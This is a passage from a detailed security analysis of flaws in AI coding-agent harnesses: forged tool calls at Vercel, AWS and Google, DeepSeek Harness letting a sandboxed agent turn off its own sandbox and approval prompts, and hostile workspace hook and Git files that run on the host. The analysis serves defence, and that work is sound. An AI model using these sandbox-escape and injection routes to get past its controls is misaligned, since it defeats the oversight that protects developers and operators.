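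Some of these values are debatable. The hostile code already has an ordinary account in the sandbox, so a scorer could reasonably have entered low privileges instead of none, which would have lowered the score. The last row, however, seems too favorable to Vercel. The records include cloud API calls among the tools an attacker might invoke, and a cloud API call can shut down a server.

The score is also a poor guide to how these flaws compare with others. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave a score of 8.6 to a flaw in its AgentCore service that likewise let a caller run an agent's tools without the model. According to trackr.live, AWS rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as high for the vulnerable system and none for subsequent systems, the reverse of GitHub's approach. Remote callers could also exploit AWS's flaw, but they needed an account. Much of the gap between 8.6 and 6.3 probably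 comes from where each organization counted the harm. An operator who patches in order of score would leave Vercel's adapters until later, even if those adapters could deploy to production.

CVSS has optional fields that let an operator adjust its components for a particular deployment. Several of these fields are undefined in the Linux distribution NixOS's copy of the Codex record, as expected in a public database. For the test-repair service, the confidentiality harm would be small if `readIssue` could reach only public issues, but the integrity harm would stay high as long as `deployPreview` could publish under the service's name.

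### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes this kind of mistake in a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing data with its output. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

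The compiler was a deputy because it acted for someone else. It had its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the output, but when it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. A longer list of forbidden files would have protected the billing data, but not important files added to the directory later.

Hardy's remedy was capability security. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it, and a program can't forge one. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would keep a separate capability for its statistics. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Redirecting a program's output to a file in Linux works similarly. The shell opens the file with the user's rights and passes the open file to the program, so the program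 never needs to interpret a file name.

Vercel's relay was in the same position as the compiler. Its connection to the host lets it run every tool in the session. The install hook can't run tools itself, but it can name one, and the unpatched relay would run that tool with its own authority. To prevent this, a relay needs evidence of who made each request. In a harness, that evidence should come from the model's tool call, because the application agreed to run tools for the model but not for other programs.

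The model can also be a confused deputy, because it can request tools and it reads text from strangers who can't. Prompt injection lets an attacker use the model's authority, much as the user used the compiler's.

### The same mistake at Amazon and Google

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented the Vercel flaws at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, along with flaws at Amazon and Google. They called the pattern CoreBreak. In each case, the software received input that looked like an authorized tool call and ran it without verifying that the model had produced it.

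| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | The fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | An account with access to the agent | A tool call the caller had put in the last message | AWS's server rejects such calls |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, approvals | A way to put events in the session's history | An approval that didn't have to match the original call | Version 2.5.0 compares the approval with the recorded tool and arguments |
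| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumed sessions | A way to submit messages containing tool calls | A tool call in a user's message | Version 2.5.0 rejects it |
| Vercel's Codex and OpenCode adapters | Code in a Linux sandbox during a session with host tools | A helper's path in the command line | The relay requires a one-time authorization for the exact call |

Google's approval flaw is the most worrying for operators who rely on a person to approve sensitive calls. The Hacker News reports that Google's software didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent or needed approval. An attacker could therefore forge an approval for a call nobody had reviewed. trackr.live adds that an approval record from an older version can't by itself prove that the person saw the arguments the software later ran.

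AWS fixed its managed service by 31 July but left similar behaviour in Strands, an open-source Python library that the researchers say the service is built on. As of 5 August, Strands still ran a tool directly if the latest message in a conversation contained a call to it. In April, a contributor proposed removing this shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS instead tells developers to treat the message history as trusted input and to keep callers from influencing it.

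That position is defensible because an agent that stops partway through a tool call needs some way to resume, and the shortcut is safe if only the framework writes the history. But each developer then has to keep untrusted input out of the history, and some won't know that they have to. Vercel made a similar assumption about the sandbox when it trusted a process because of a path in its command line.

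### What a relay can check about a request

The relay's choice of evidence determines who can fool it.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Who can forge or copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Network origin | The request came from within the sandbox | Every process there has it already |
| User account | Which account the caller runs under | Any process under the same account |
| Command line | What text started the caller | Anyone who can start a process |
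| Shared secret | The caller has obtained the secret | Any process that can read it from the runtime's memory, files or environment |
| One-time grant | The bridge has just seen this exact call | Whoever controls the runtime or the bridge, or copies a pending request in time |

Network origin is the weakest evidence in this setting. A relay on the loopback interface can't be reached from the internet, but the attacker's code is already running locally. OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026) describes how OpenCode once mistakenly trusted local processes, automatically starting a server that accepted their commands without authentication. Network origin becomes useful only if the agent's commands run in their own network namespace.

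If the relay listens on a Unix socket, the kernel can report the caller's account, and ordinary programs can't fake that information. This helps only if the operator runs the agent runtime and its commands under different accounts. By default, a command inherits the account of the program that starts it, so the hook and the runtime would have the same account.

Stricter process checks wouldn't have fixed the `/proc` check, because identifying the program that makes a call doesn't show that the model asked for that call. The relay could have gotten the caller's real executable from the kernel, but `host-tool-mcp.mjs` is a Node.js script, and Node.js also runs the tests and install hooks of most JavaScript projects. Even a perfect test for the genuine helper would fail, because hostile code could start that helper and have it make the request, which would make the helper another confused deputy.

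A secret is harder to forge, and Vercel's bridge uses a secret token to keep outsiders who find the sandbox's exposed port from using the connection between the bridge and the host. According to the AI SDK documentation, developers can replace the default token with one from their own function, which receives the sandbox's identifier. The result must be secret, presumably because anyone who learned the identifier and the method could work out a token computed from the identifier alone.

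The documentation doesn't say whether the token also protects the relay. In the unpatched adapters, the install hook didn't need the token, because it sent its request to the relay and the bridge then forwarded the request over a connection it had already authenticated. Requiring the token at the relay would have helped only if the runtime could keep the token from other processes running under its account. The token would also have been far too broad, since anyone who stole it could have used it for every tool and every input while it remained valid.

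Vercel has used secrets more successfully elsewhere in the AI SDK. On 10 June, a month before the relay fix, it merged a change that stops clients from forging a person's approval of a tool call. The Hacker News reports that Vercel credited the finding to Anthropic's security team and its Claude model. Developers can now have the host sign approvals with an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. The client carries the approval back to the host but can't alter it without the key. The method works because the key stays on the host, away from the untrusted code in the sandbox.

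The one-time grant avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a lasting secret. It lets the runtime make one call that the model has already specified. It resembles a capability, but a capability is something the caller holds. According to Vercel's records, the grant is matched on the tool name and input, which any process could present. A version closer to a true capability would attach an unguessable value to each model call and require the runtime to return it with the request. But Codex and OpenCode would have to carry that value through their own code, and Vercel doesn't control either of them.

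### The install hook after the fix

In a patched test-repair service, the hook still runs during installation and requests `deployPreview`, but its command line no longer affects the relay's decision. The relay refuses the request because the model has requested only a shell command, so there is no matching grant.

Later the tests pass, and the model calls `deployPreview` for the repaired branch. The bridge detects the call and records a grant for that tool and branch. When the runtime's request arrives, the relay matches it to the grant and uses the grant up, and the host deploys the branch. A background process left over from the install hook can't repeat the request because the grant has been used. Even before the grant was used, the process couldn't have deployed a different branch with it.

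If the relay matches requests only on tool name and input, as the records describe, a hostile process may be able to get a tool's result by sending an identical request just before the runtime does. The host would still carry out only the call the model made, but the relay would refuse the runtime's request. This is mostly a nuisance for `deployPreview`, but it would be a leak if the tool returned a secret, although hostile code under the runtime's account might be able to read the secret after it arrived anyway. Running commands under a separate account or in a separate network namespace would make this race much harder to win.

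The grant also depends on the runtime reporting the model's calls accurately and promptly. According to AI SDK, Codex doesn't report calls to two of its built-in tools in some resumed sessions. If this happened with a host-executed tool, the relay would refuse a legitimate request. Refusing is the safer way to fail, but a developer under pressure to fix failed jobs might be tempted to bring back something like the old fallback.

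The fix also makes a larger assumption, that hostile code hasn't tampered with the bridge. The adapter installs the bridge's dependencies in the sandbox when the first session starts, and the bridge runs there alongside the customer's code. If hostile code can change the bridge's files before it starts, or interfere with its memory afterwards, the bridge may report a model call that never happened. The host couldn't detect this by comparing the call with the request, because it receives both from the bridge. The fix therefore blocks the easy way to forge a call, but protecting the bridge itself depends on the sandbox's file permissions, user accounts and namespaces.

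The two CVE records don't name Vercel's Claude Code adapter, which has a similar bridge and token. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the adapter's relay for the same weakness. The Codex adapter has changed since its CVE record, which describes a package built on Codex's software development kit. AI SDK now describes a connection to the Codex app-server, a different interface. A security team that reviewed version 1.0.29 would need to review how the current version observes model calls.

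Even when the bridge works correctly, a grant shows only that the model made the call. Suppose the install hook fails to get past the relay and instead prints a message claiming that project policy requires previewing a certain branch before testing. The model reads the message as part of the installation output and calls `deployPreview`. The bridge receives a real call, the relay finds a valid grant, and the host publishes the attacker's branch.

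The patch still makes the attack harder. On the unpatched relay, the hook could choose the tool and its input at any time during the session, and the conversation would contain no sign of the request. Now the hook has to get the model to make the call, which may fail, and the attempt leaves a trace in the conversation. The application can also require a person's approval before the host runs the tool.

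## Access to the harness's own settings

The test-repair service has a rule that a person must approve every deployment. If hostile code gets one forged `deployPreview` request past the relay, the host publishes one branch. If the code can instead change the rule from "ask first" to "never ask", every later deployment in the session goes ahead without review, including any that an injected message causes the model to request.

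People and programs change a harness's permissions, approvals and sandbox mode through its control interface, which may be a browser page, a local server, a command-line option or a settings file. Developers need this interface because some jobs require more access than others, but the code that the settings restrict must not be able to use it. A process can't normally remove a bubblewrap or Landlock restriction from itself, but it can get around the restriction if it can get the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, to start the next command without it.

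### The DeepSeek Harness flaw

In August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program that runs coding agents on a developer's computer. The developer controls it through a browser page that sends commands to a local web server. According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533*, the project gained more than 215,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, though stars reflect interest more than actual use.

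The same server accepted changes to a session's settings without authentication. OX Security found that a sandboxed agent could use one shell command to switch its own session to `danger-full-access` mode and turn off approval prompts. Every later command in that session ran outside the sandbox.

The sandbox didn't prevent this because it restricted only where commands could write. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's reference for the affected release, which states that "reads and network access are not confined". Commands could therefore reach the server over loopback, and the harness gave the agent's shell the server's address and the session's identifier. The harness asked for approval only when a command requested more access than its session already had. This command changed the session's setting while running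 with ordinary access, so no approval prompt appeared.

To check that the sandbox had been working, OX Security started two sessions with the same defaults and had both try to write to a folder outside the workspace. The session that had changed its settings succeeded, and the sandbox blocked the other. The harness's log attributed the change to the user, so it would have looked like the developer's own decision.

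OX Security describes the attack as prompt injection, but a hostile package could probably have done the same without involving the model. If the harness supplied the address and identifier as environment variables, an install script started from the agent's shell would normally have inherited both.

### What the CVE record leaves out

The official record of the flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), focuses on a different mistake. The Host header of a web request names the server the client wants to reach. DeepSeek Harness accepted a request if this header named a local address, without checking where the connection came from. The client writes the header, so a remote program could claim to be local. The record classifies this as CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. Vercel's relay had a similar flaw because it trusted a caller's command line.

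The check did protect against an attack called DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website gets a visitor's browser to send requests to a server on the visitor's own computer. The browser puts the website's domain in the Host header, and the site can't change it, so the check rejects the request. Programs other than browsers can set the header to any value, so the check doesn't stop them. The check "is not an auth layer", according to a comment in DeepSeek's code, but the server had no authentication.

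Checking the connection's real origin would have stopped a remote attacker but not a sandboxed agent, because a command that shares the host's loopback interface connects from a local address and doesn't need to forge the header. The remote attack also required the developer to have forwarded the port, for example through an SSH tunnel, while the attack from the sandbox worked on a default installation. The record doesn't mention sandboxed agents, so a developer who read only that could reasonably have concluded that an unforwarded port was safe.

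VulnCheck, the company that issued the CVE number, rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. It assumed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with no special conditions, which overstates how easy the attack is, given the forwarded port. The high rating is still a better guide for operators than the 6.3 that GitHub gave the Vercel flaws, because a successful attack let the agent do anything the developer's account could do.

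### Linux, macOS and the fix

The flaw affected Linux as well as macOS. On Linux, DeepSeek Harness used bubblewrap to give commands their own process namespace but left them in the host's network namespace. A command couldn't list the harness's process but could still connect to the harness's server. On macOS the harness used Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, with a policy that blocked file writes and allowed everything else.

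In its test, OX Security tried to write to `/home/ubuntu`, the usual home directory on an Ubuntu machine, so the published demonstration appears to have run on Linux. The harness could also use Landlock, but OX Security doesn't describe the harness's network rules under Landlock. DeepSeek said network access was unconfined by default, which suggests that the server was reachable under Landlock too.

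OX Security reported the flaw to VulnCheck on 24 August. DeepSeek released a fix in version 0.1.2-alpha.1 on 27 August, and OX Security confirmed three days later that it worked. VulnCheck published the record on 8 September. Versions up to and including 0.1.1-rc.2 are vulnerable. The Hacker News lists 0.1.2-alpha.2 as the first fixed release on npm, so people installing the harness from npm should use that version or a later one.

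Neither the record nor OX Security's report explains what DeepSeek changed. A team that depends on the harness should check whether the server now authenticates its callers and whether the sandbox now blocks loopback. DeepSeek recommends running the harness in a dedicated virtual machine or container with limited privileges. An agent that turns off its sandbox inside a virtual machine can then access everything in that machine, including any credentials the developer put there, but not the developer's computer.

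### A container weakened by its own configuration

Instead of turning a sandbox off, an attacker may be able to make the harness build a weak one. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can run its tools in a Docker container. NVD's *CVE-2026-27002 Detail*, published in February 2026, describes a flaw with a severity of 7.7 that let injected configuration add dangerous options to that container.

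| Docker option | What it does to the isolation | Workaround for older versions |
|---|---|---|
| Bind mount | Makes a host directory or socket available inside | Don't mount system directories or Docker's socket |
| Host networking | Puts the container on the host's network, loopback included | Keep the default of no network, or use Docker's separate bridge network |
| Unconfined seccomp | Removes the filter on system calls | Keep a seccomp profile |
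| Unconfined AppArmor | Removes the limits set by AppArmor, a Linux access-control system | Keep an AppArmor profile |

Host networking would recreate the conditions of the DeepSeek flaw, since a tool in the container could connect to any control server on the host's loopback interface. Mounting Docker's control socket would be even worse. In either case the container would still start normally, so an operator who checked only that it was running would not notice the problem.

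NVD doesn't describe how an attacker would inject the configuration. GitHub scored the attack as requiring user involvement and a condition beyond the attacker's control, so it was probably less direct than the one on DeepSeek Harness.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.15. The program now rejects host networking and unconfined profiles when it checks its configuration, and blocks dangerous settings again when it assembles the command that creates the container. The second check is more valuable because it covers the options Docker actually receives, whatever file or function supplied them. The security audit also flags dangerous settings. Separately, the developers tell users not to mount the host's Docker socket into an agent's sandbox.

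### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox can also be missing because a required program is absent or the operating system is unsupported. A harness fails open if it continues without the sandbox, and fails closed if it stops.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox if a dependency is missing or the platform is unsupported, even when a user has turned the sandbox on. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit at startup instead.

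Suppose the test-repair service used Claude Code's own sandbox, and an engineer left bubblewrap out of an updated server image. With the default setting, every job would run its customer's code without the command sandbox. The tests would still pass and customers would get their repairs, so the engineer might not notice for weeks unless someone read the warnings. With `failIfUnavailable` set, every job would fail immediately and somebody would fix the image that day.

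Other harnesses make similar choices. On Linux, ZeroClaw's automatic setting tries Landlock, bubblewrap, Firejail (another sandboxing tool) and Docker in turn, and runs with no sandbox if none is available. Codewhale's *Sandbox threat model* explains that on Linux its agent uses bubblewrap only if the user has opted in and the program is present, and otherwise reports "none". The document also warns that selecting the `workspace-write` mode does not confirm that an operating-system sandbox is available.

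A harness can also fail closed on a single request and keep running. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that since version 0.150.0 Codex has blocked access to a file path when it can't determine which rule applies. Some Linux users may see new "permission denied" errors after upgrading, because their agents had relied on the earlier behaviour without anyone knowing.

When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to rerun it outside. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing a command also approves its unsandboxed retry without a prompt, so a developer who allowed `curl` to avoid being asked about it has also let it run with full access. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries, but the `failIfUnavailable` setting doesn't affect them.

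GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Openclaude package* (2026) treats the same arrangement as a vulnerability in OpenClaude, another agent. The model, which the project's own threat model classed as untrusted, could set the parameter that disables the sandbox, so an injected prompt could lead it to run any command on the host. Whether a retry option is a flaw depends largely on who has to approve it.

### Design rules and their costs

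**The harness should authenticate every control request.** Being on the same machine or having an ordinary session shouldn't be enough to change policy. OpenClaw also had a flaw of this kind. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) describes a local service that let non-owners claim to be the owner by altering a header. According to the maintainers' account in Kodem's *CVE-2026-44118*, the service now issues separate tokens to owners and other callers, and uses only the token to decide who is the owner.

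A token makes scripts and plugins harder to set up, since each one that changes settings needs its own way to get the token. Developers also have to keep the token away from the agent's commands. This would have been awkward in DeepSeek Harness, where sandboxed commands could read any file the developer could. The agent could have read a token stored in an ordinary file or in its shell's environment.

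**The control interface should be unreachable from the sandbox.** A separate network namespace blocks access to a server on the host's loopback interface, and Codex blocks network access in its default mode. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the agent inside a sandbox and keeps the gateway that controls the agent's connections outside it. The gateway also has its own authentication layer. When sandboxed code can read many files, blocking the connection matters more than authentication, because a process that can't connect can't use a stolen token.

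The drawback is that local development depends heavily on loopback. A developer can't simply open the agent's test website in a browser, and the project's tests can't reach a database on the host. The software company makandra ran into the second problem with Claude Code. Its *Claude Code Sandbox* tells developers to allow connections to all Unix sockets so that tests can run, and acknowledges that this makes every socket on the system available to sandboxed commands. The company considers this risk acceptable because Claude would otherwise have to run unsandboxed more often. That may be true, but on a machine where the developer can use Docker's socket, a sandboxed command could use it too. A separate database inside the sandbox would be safer but take more work to maintain.

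**Sandboxed processes should be able to tighten policy but never loosen it.** An agent could usefully give up network access while it runs an unfamiliar build script, but restoring that access should require a decision from outside the sandbox. The same principle applies to settings files in the workspace. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's setting could re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user had turned off; now they stay off.

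Someone then has to answer each request for more access. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks the user, who can grant the request for one action, for the rest of the thread or permanently. The longer grants save time, but they apply to code the agent hasn't yet downloaded. Nobody watches the test-repair service's jobs, so its operator has to choose the permissions in advance and accept that jobs on a few unusual repositories will fail.

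**Stopping when isolation is unavailable** can cause outages. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so a company that required it everywhere would lock out developers who use Claude Code there. Anthropic suggests limiting the requirement to macOS and Linux, or having Windows users work in WSL2 or a container. The first option leaves the Windows machines unprotected, so a company that handles untrusted code should choose the second.

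Some tools, such as Docker's command-line program, don't work in the sandbox. Claude Code lets users list them as exceptions that run with full access. Anthropic warns that an exception for `docker compose` lets Claude write the program's configuration file and then run the program outside the sandbox. An exception is therefore safe only if the agent can't control what the excepted program reads. A service that runs strangers' repositories is usually better off doing without such tools or giving each job a disposable virtual machine to run them in.

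## Files written in the sandbox and trusted outside it

Besides `docker compose`, many programs on a developer's computer run outside the sandbox and act on files the agent can write, and most of them need no exception. The code editor, Git and the harness all read files from the project folder, and some of those files contain commands to run. A hostile install script can write one of these files without breaking the sandbox's rules. Later, a program on the host runs the command with the developer's permissions.

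The script may have finished long before then. Stopping it, or deleting the whole sandbox, doesn't help if the file is still in the project folder. Blocking the network doesn't help either. The attack on DeepSeek Harness needed a connection to a running server, but this one needs only permission to write in the workspace, which a coding agent must have to do its job.

### Which programs trust which files

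Developers put commands in project files so that everyone on a team gets the same build, checks and tools. That was reasonably safe while people wrote those files and colleagues could review them. Now an agent, or any package it installs, can write them too.

| Class of file | Program that trusts it | When the program runs something |
|---|---|---|
| Agent settings and hooks | A coding agent's harness | At set events, such as the start of a session or the end of a turn |
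| Editor tasks | The code editor | When a developer opens the project |
| Git hooks and configuration | Git, or an editor's Git integration | On a commit or push, or during a routine scan of the repository |
| Language environments | An editor's language extension | While it looks for an interpreter |
| Build files | A build tool or package manager | During a build or an install |
| CI configuration | A continuous integration (CI) server, which builds and tests each change | On a push |

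Docker's *Isolation layers* lists most of these classes. The product it documents runs each agent in its own microVM, but the microVM does not protect against these classes if the workspace is a folder shared with the host, because the agent's changes appear on the host immediately.

Some triggers are deliberate actions, such as a build or a push, which a cautious developer can put off. Others are automatic. For example, an editor extension may start the interpreter in a Python virtual environment (a folder with the interpreter and packages for one project) just to identify it. If hostile code has replaced the interpreter, that code runs instead.

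The test-repair service's workspace exists only inside the sandbox, so nobody opens it in an editor, but its files can be dangerous once they leave. If `deployPreview` copied the whole folder to the host and ran Git or a build there, a file left by the install hook could run with the service's hosting credentials. The customer is also at risk, because one of its developers will probably open the repaired branch on a laptop.

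### Pillar Security's seven findings

On 20 July 2026 the security company Pillar Security began publishing a series on such problems. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cursor and Google's Antigravity are code editors with built-in agents.

| What let the agent through | Product | File run later? | Outcome |
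|---|---|---|---|
| Hook settings in the workspace | Cursor | Yes | Patched in 3.0.0 |
| A modified Python virtual environment | Cursor | Yes | Fixed |
| Git metadata under an unexpected name | Cursor | Yes | Patched in 3.0.0 |
| An editor task | Antigravity | Yes | Downgraded |
| A macOS sandbox policy that allowed whatever it didn't list | Antigravity | No | Downgraded |
| Access to Docker's control socket | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | No | Fixed |
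| A Git command approved by name, whatever its arguments | Codex | No | Patched in 0.95.0 |

Vendors fixed five of the seven, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the last one in the table. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would first have to trick the developer or get them to trust a malicious repository. Google has not patched either, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar counters that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk with these tools. A lower severity may be fair for an attack that needs this step, but Antigravity's users remain exposed to both.

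The Next Web also reports that three vendors have released patches. Only three vendors make the four products, so that count is right only if Google fixed the Docker problem in Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues list that problem as fixed but don't give a status for each product, so Gemini CLI users would need to check whether it was fixed there.

Pillar sells software that watches for this kind of handoff between an agent and the host, so it has a reason to emphasize how common the problem is. The vendors' patches are better evidence than Pillar's claims. Cursor's appearance in four of the seven findings doesn't make it the least safe product, because the researchers chose where to look and a full editor has more components that read the workspace than a command-line tool does.

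### A Claude hook file that Cursor ran

NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) is an official record of the hook finding. Before version 3.0.0, Cursor's desktop program could run hook commands from `.claude/settings.local.json`, a workspace settings file, without asking the user to approve them. A malicious repository could include the file, or the agent could create it. The commands ran with the user's permissions when an agent's turn ended.

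NVD lists sandbox escape, access to local data and persistence across turns among the possible effects. Persistence means the hook could run again after the next turn, even if the developer had undone everything it did the first time. Version 3.0.0 fixes the flaw, but the NVD record doesn't describe the change.

The file belongs to Claude Code, a competing product. Barbaste and colleagues found that harness developers increasingly adopt each other's formats. Codex copied Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word, and OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugins. Their study doesn't cover Cursor, but Cursor may have read the file to make switching from Claude Code easier. Because Cursor read the file, a developer who had never installed Claude Code could be attacked through Claude Code's settings.

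GitHub scored the flaw 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the Vercel flaws. It counted all the harm against the vulnerable system, meaning Cursor and the computer it runs on, and none against other systems. It also rated user interaction as "passive", meaning the victim only has to keep using the editor normally. One of the two weakness classes GitHub chose, CWE-829, fits especially well because it covers software that loads functionality from a source outside its control.

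GCVE (2026) republishes the full record, including a 16 June assessment in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as total and found no sign of exploitation. That last finding came about a month before Pillar's series drew attention to the flaw, so it is weak evidence about what attackers have done since.

### Whether this counts as an escape

Pillar calls its series a week of sandbox escapes, but according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, the researchers see the problem as a trust issue rather than a classic escape. The wording matters because vendors usually won't fix a reported problem that they don't consider a vulnerability.

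In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of the security company Cymulate describe how sandboxed code could write settings that a harness later applied on the host. They reported similar flaws to three vendors. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code within 16 days. After 90 days, Google had neither fixed the one in Gemini CLI nor announced a decision. OpenAI closed the report on Codex as "informational", arguing that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file needed the user's approval.

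Kalendarov and colleagues replied that Codex's file-editing tool could create the settings folder without approval if the folder didn't exist yet, as is normal in a new project. One setting specifies a command to run after each turn, usually to show a notification, and Codex ran that command outside the sandbox. OpenAI didn't respond to this.

OpenAI is right that the demonstration depended on misleading the model, since the model's own editing tool wrote the file. But a sandbox should protect the host even when somebody has misled the model. If it works only when the model behaves well, it adds little protection beyond the model's training.

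Other reports depend on what the user has agreed to. Many harnesses ask whether to trust a folder when the user first opens it, and load its settings if the user agrees. Suppose a developer marks a company repository as trusted in January and works on it with the sandbox on. In August, the harness runs a hostile hook from the project's settings. Whether the developer consented to running the hook depends on how it got into the settings.

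The vendors' case is strongest when the hook was already in the repository when the developer trusted the folder, because the developer could have looked. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* showed that a repository could define an MCP server and approve it in its own settings. The server then started outside any sandbox as soon as the user trusted the folder. Anthropic's position on this finding is that a user who accepts the trust prompt consents to the project's entire configuration.

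Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the boundary, but it argues that users aren't told enough to consent. Claude Code's older prompt warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it let users continue with those servers off. Since version 2.1 the prompt has been generic. Gemini CLI's prompt lists the servers by name, so a more informative prompt is possible. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* points out that Claude Code's official GitHub Action shows no prompt at all, because a CI server has no terminal to show one in. Nobody can consent in that case, even if the hostile file came from an outsider's pull request.

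If someone used a colleague's stolen account to add the hook in July, the developer had approved the folder before the hook existed. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all kept the original approval after such a change. All three vendors closed these reports too. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents and that teams should rely on code review. OpenAI was worried that repeated prompts would tire users out.

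Mindgard replies that the prompts would be rare because these settings seldom change, and that a reviewer could easily miss one changed word in a large pull request. Mindgard has the better argument, mainly because other vendors already do what it asks. In 2025, Cursor fixed a similar flaw, in which its approval covered an MCP server's name but not the command that starts it. Microsoft's VS Code asks users to confirm trust again when a server's configuration changes. Still, code review gives a team some chance to catch the hook before it reaches the developer's computer.

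The vendors' argument fails if a new dependency's install script wrote the hook from inside the sandbox. Nobody could have reviewed the file because nobody committed it, and trusting a company's repository doesn't mean trusting every package it installs. Vendors can fairly object that the attacker already needed to run code, but the developer turned on the sandbox so that such code could run without harming the host.

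Anthropic's decisions roughly follow this division. It fixed the flaw that let sandboxed code create a settings file, and declined the reports about files that arrive with the repository. The record for the Cursor flaw covers files from both sources. Vendors can also judge the same report differently. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes an attack in which the user approves an edit to a local file and the agent changes a system file instead. Wiz reported it to six vendors. Amazon Web Services, Cursor and Google fixed it, Augment and Windsurf had not finished a fix, and Anthropic rejected it as "outside our threat model". An attack can therefore still work after a vendor rejects the report, because the rejection reflects what the vendor has promised to protect.

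### Read-only paths in a writable workspace

The most direct defence is to make the dangerous files read-only inside the sandbox and leave the rest of the workspace writable. The hard part is listing every path that needs protection.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox had such a list, but before version 2.1.2 it protected `.claude/settings.json` only if the file existed when the sandbox started, and most projects don't have that file. Hostile code could create it, and the next session on the host would run the hooks in it. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-25725, after Cymulate's report. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend protecting the path whether or not the file exists, or making the whole settings folder read-only. Until they could upgrade, users could create a harmless settings file themselves, which the sandbox would then protect.

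Another weakness is protecting files by name. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes an earlier Cursor flaw that let an agent write to poorly protected Git settings, including hooks, which Git would later run outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5. But a repository's metadata doesn't have to be in a folder called `.git`, and Pillar found that Cursor's path rules still missed metadata stored elsewhere until version 3.0.0. A list of protected names has to cover every location that Git accepts and every file format that the product has borrowed from its competitors.

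A hard link is a directory entry that gives an existing file a second path. Docker warns that if a file in a shared workspace is a hard link to one outside it, the agent can change the outside file through the workspace, because the access rules check only the path the agent used.

Code in the sandbox may also be able to write to folders outside the workspace. Kalendarov and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's container could write to the user's personal settings folder, so a change made during one job could affect every project on the computer.

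Some files have to stay writable because the agent's work can require changing them. An agent that fixes a JavaScript project may need to edit `package.json`, which lists the dependencies and can also define install hooks. Installing Python packages changes the virtual environment.

### Ignoring the project's settings

A harness can instead leave the files writable but not load them. Vercel's Claude Code adapter does this, so it also doesn't load the project's skills and AGENTS.md. According to AI SDK, this is because Claude Code has no separate switch for them. An application could read AGENTS.md itself and add the text to the prompt. Hostile text there could still mislead the model, but it couldn't start a program directly.

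The adapter runs Claude Code inside the sandbox, so a project hook would not have reached the host directly, but it would have run beside the bridge without any request from the model. MCP servers are controlled separately, through the adapter's `strictMcpConfig` setting, which restricts Claude Code to the servers the application lists. A developer who doesn't want servers from the repository should turn it on.

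Companies that run Claude Code on laptops can block just the riskiest settings and keep using AGENTS.md and the team's skills. Adversa AI recommends an administrator's settings file that stops a project from approving its own MCP servers, since nothing in the repository can override that file.

A less drastic option is to load the settings but ask the user again whenever they change. Mindgard suggests storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for each settings file and each script it refers to. If a hash changes, the harness shows the user the difference and waits for approval. Codex already computes a hash for a project's configuration, so OpenAI would have less to build. The method works badly for a hook that runs a script the agent often edits, because every edit would trigger an approval prompt. In an unattended service, nobody can approve the change, so the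 harness would have to refuse the changed file.

These measures protect only the harness that applies them. Vercel's adapter may ignore a hostile hook file that the customer's own copy of Claude Code later loads. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. That would reduce the harm from any file the list missed, but Git and most editor extensions come from other developers and don't account for the sandbox.

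### Working on a copy

If the agent works on a copy, its writes don't directly change files on the host. Docker's *Workflow patterns* compares several arrangements by when the agent's changes reach the host. With a direct mount, they arrive immediately. In clone mode, Docker mounts the original repository read-only and the agent works on a private clone inside the microVM, so its changes stay there until someone fetches or pushes them. A sandbox can also have no host folder and send its branches to a shared Git server.

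A separate branch or worktree in the same repository doesn't provide this protection. An older Docker page, *Workspace trust*, calls the branch option "a workflow convenience, not a security boundary", because the agent still had the full repository mounted.

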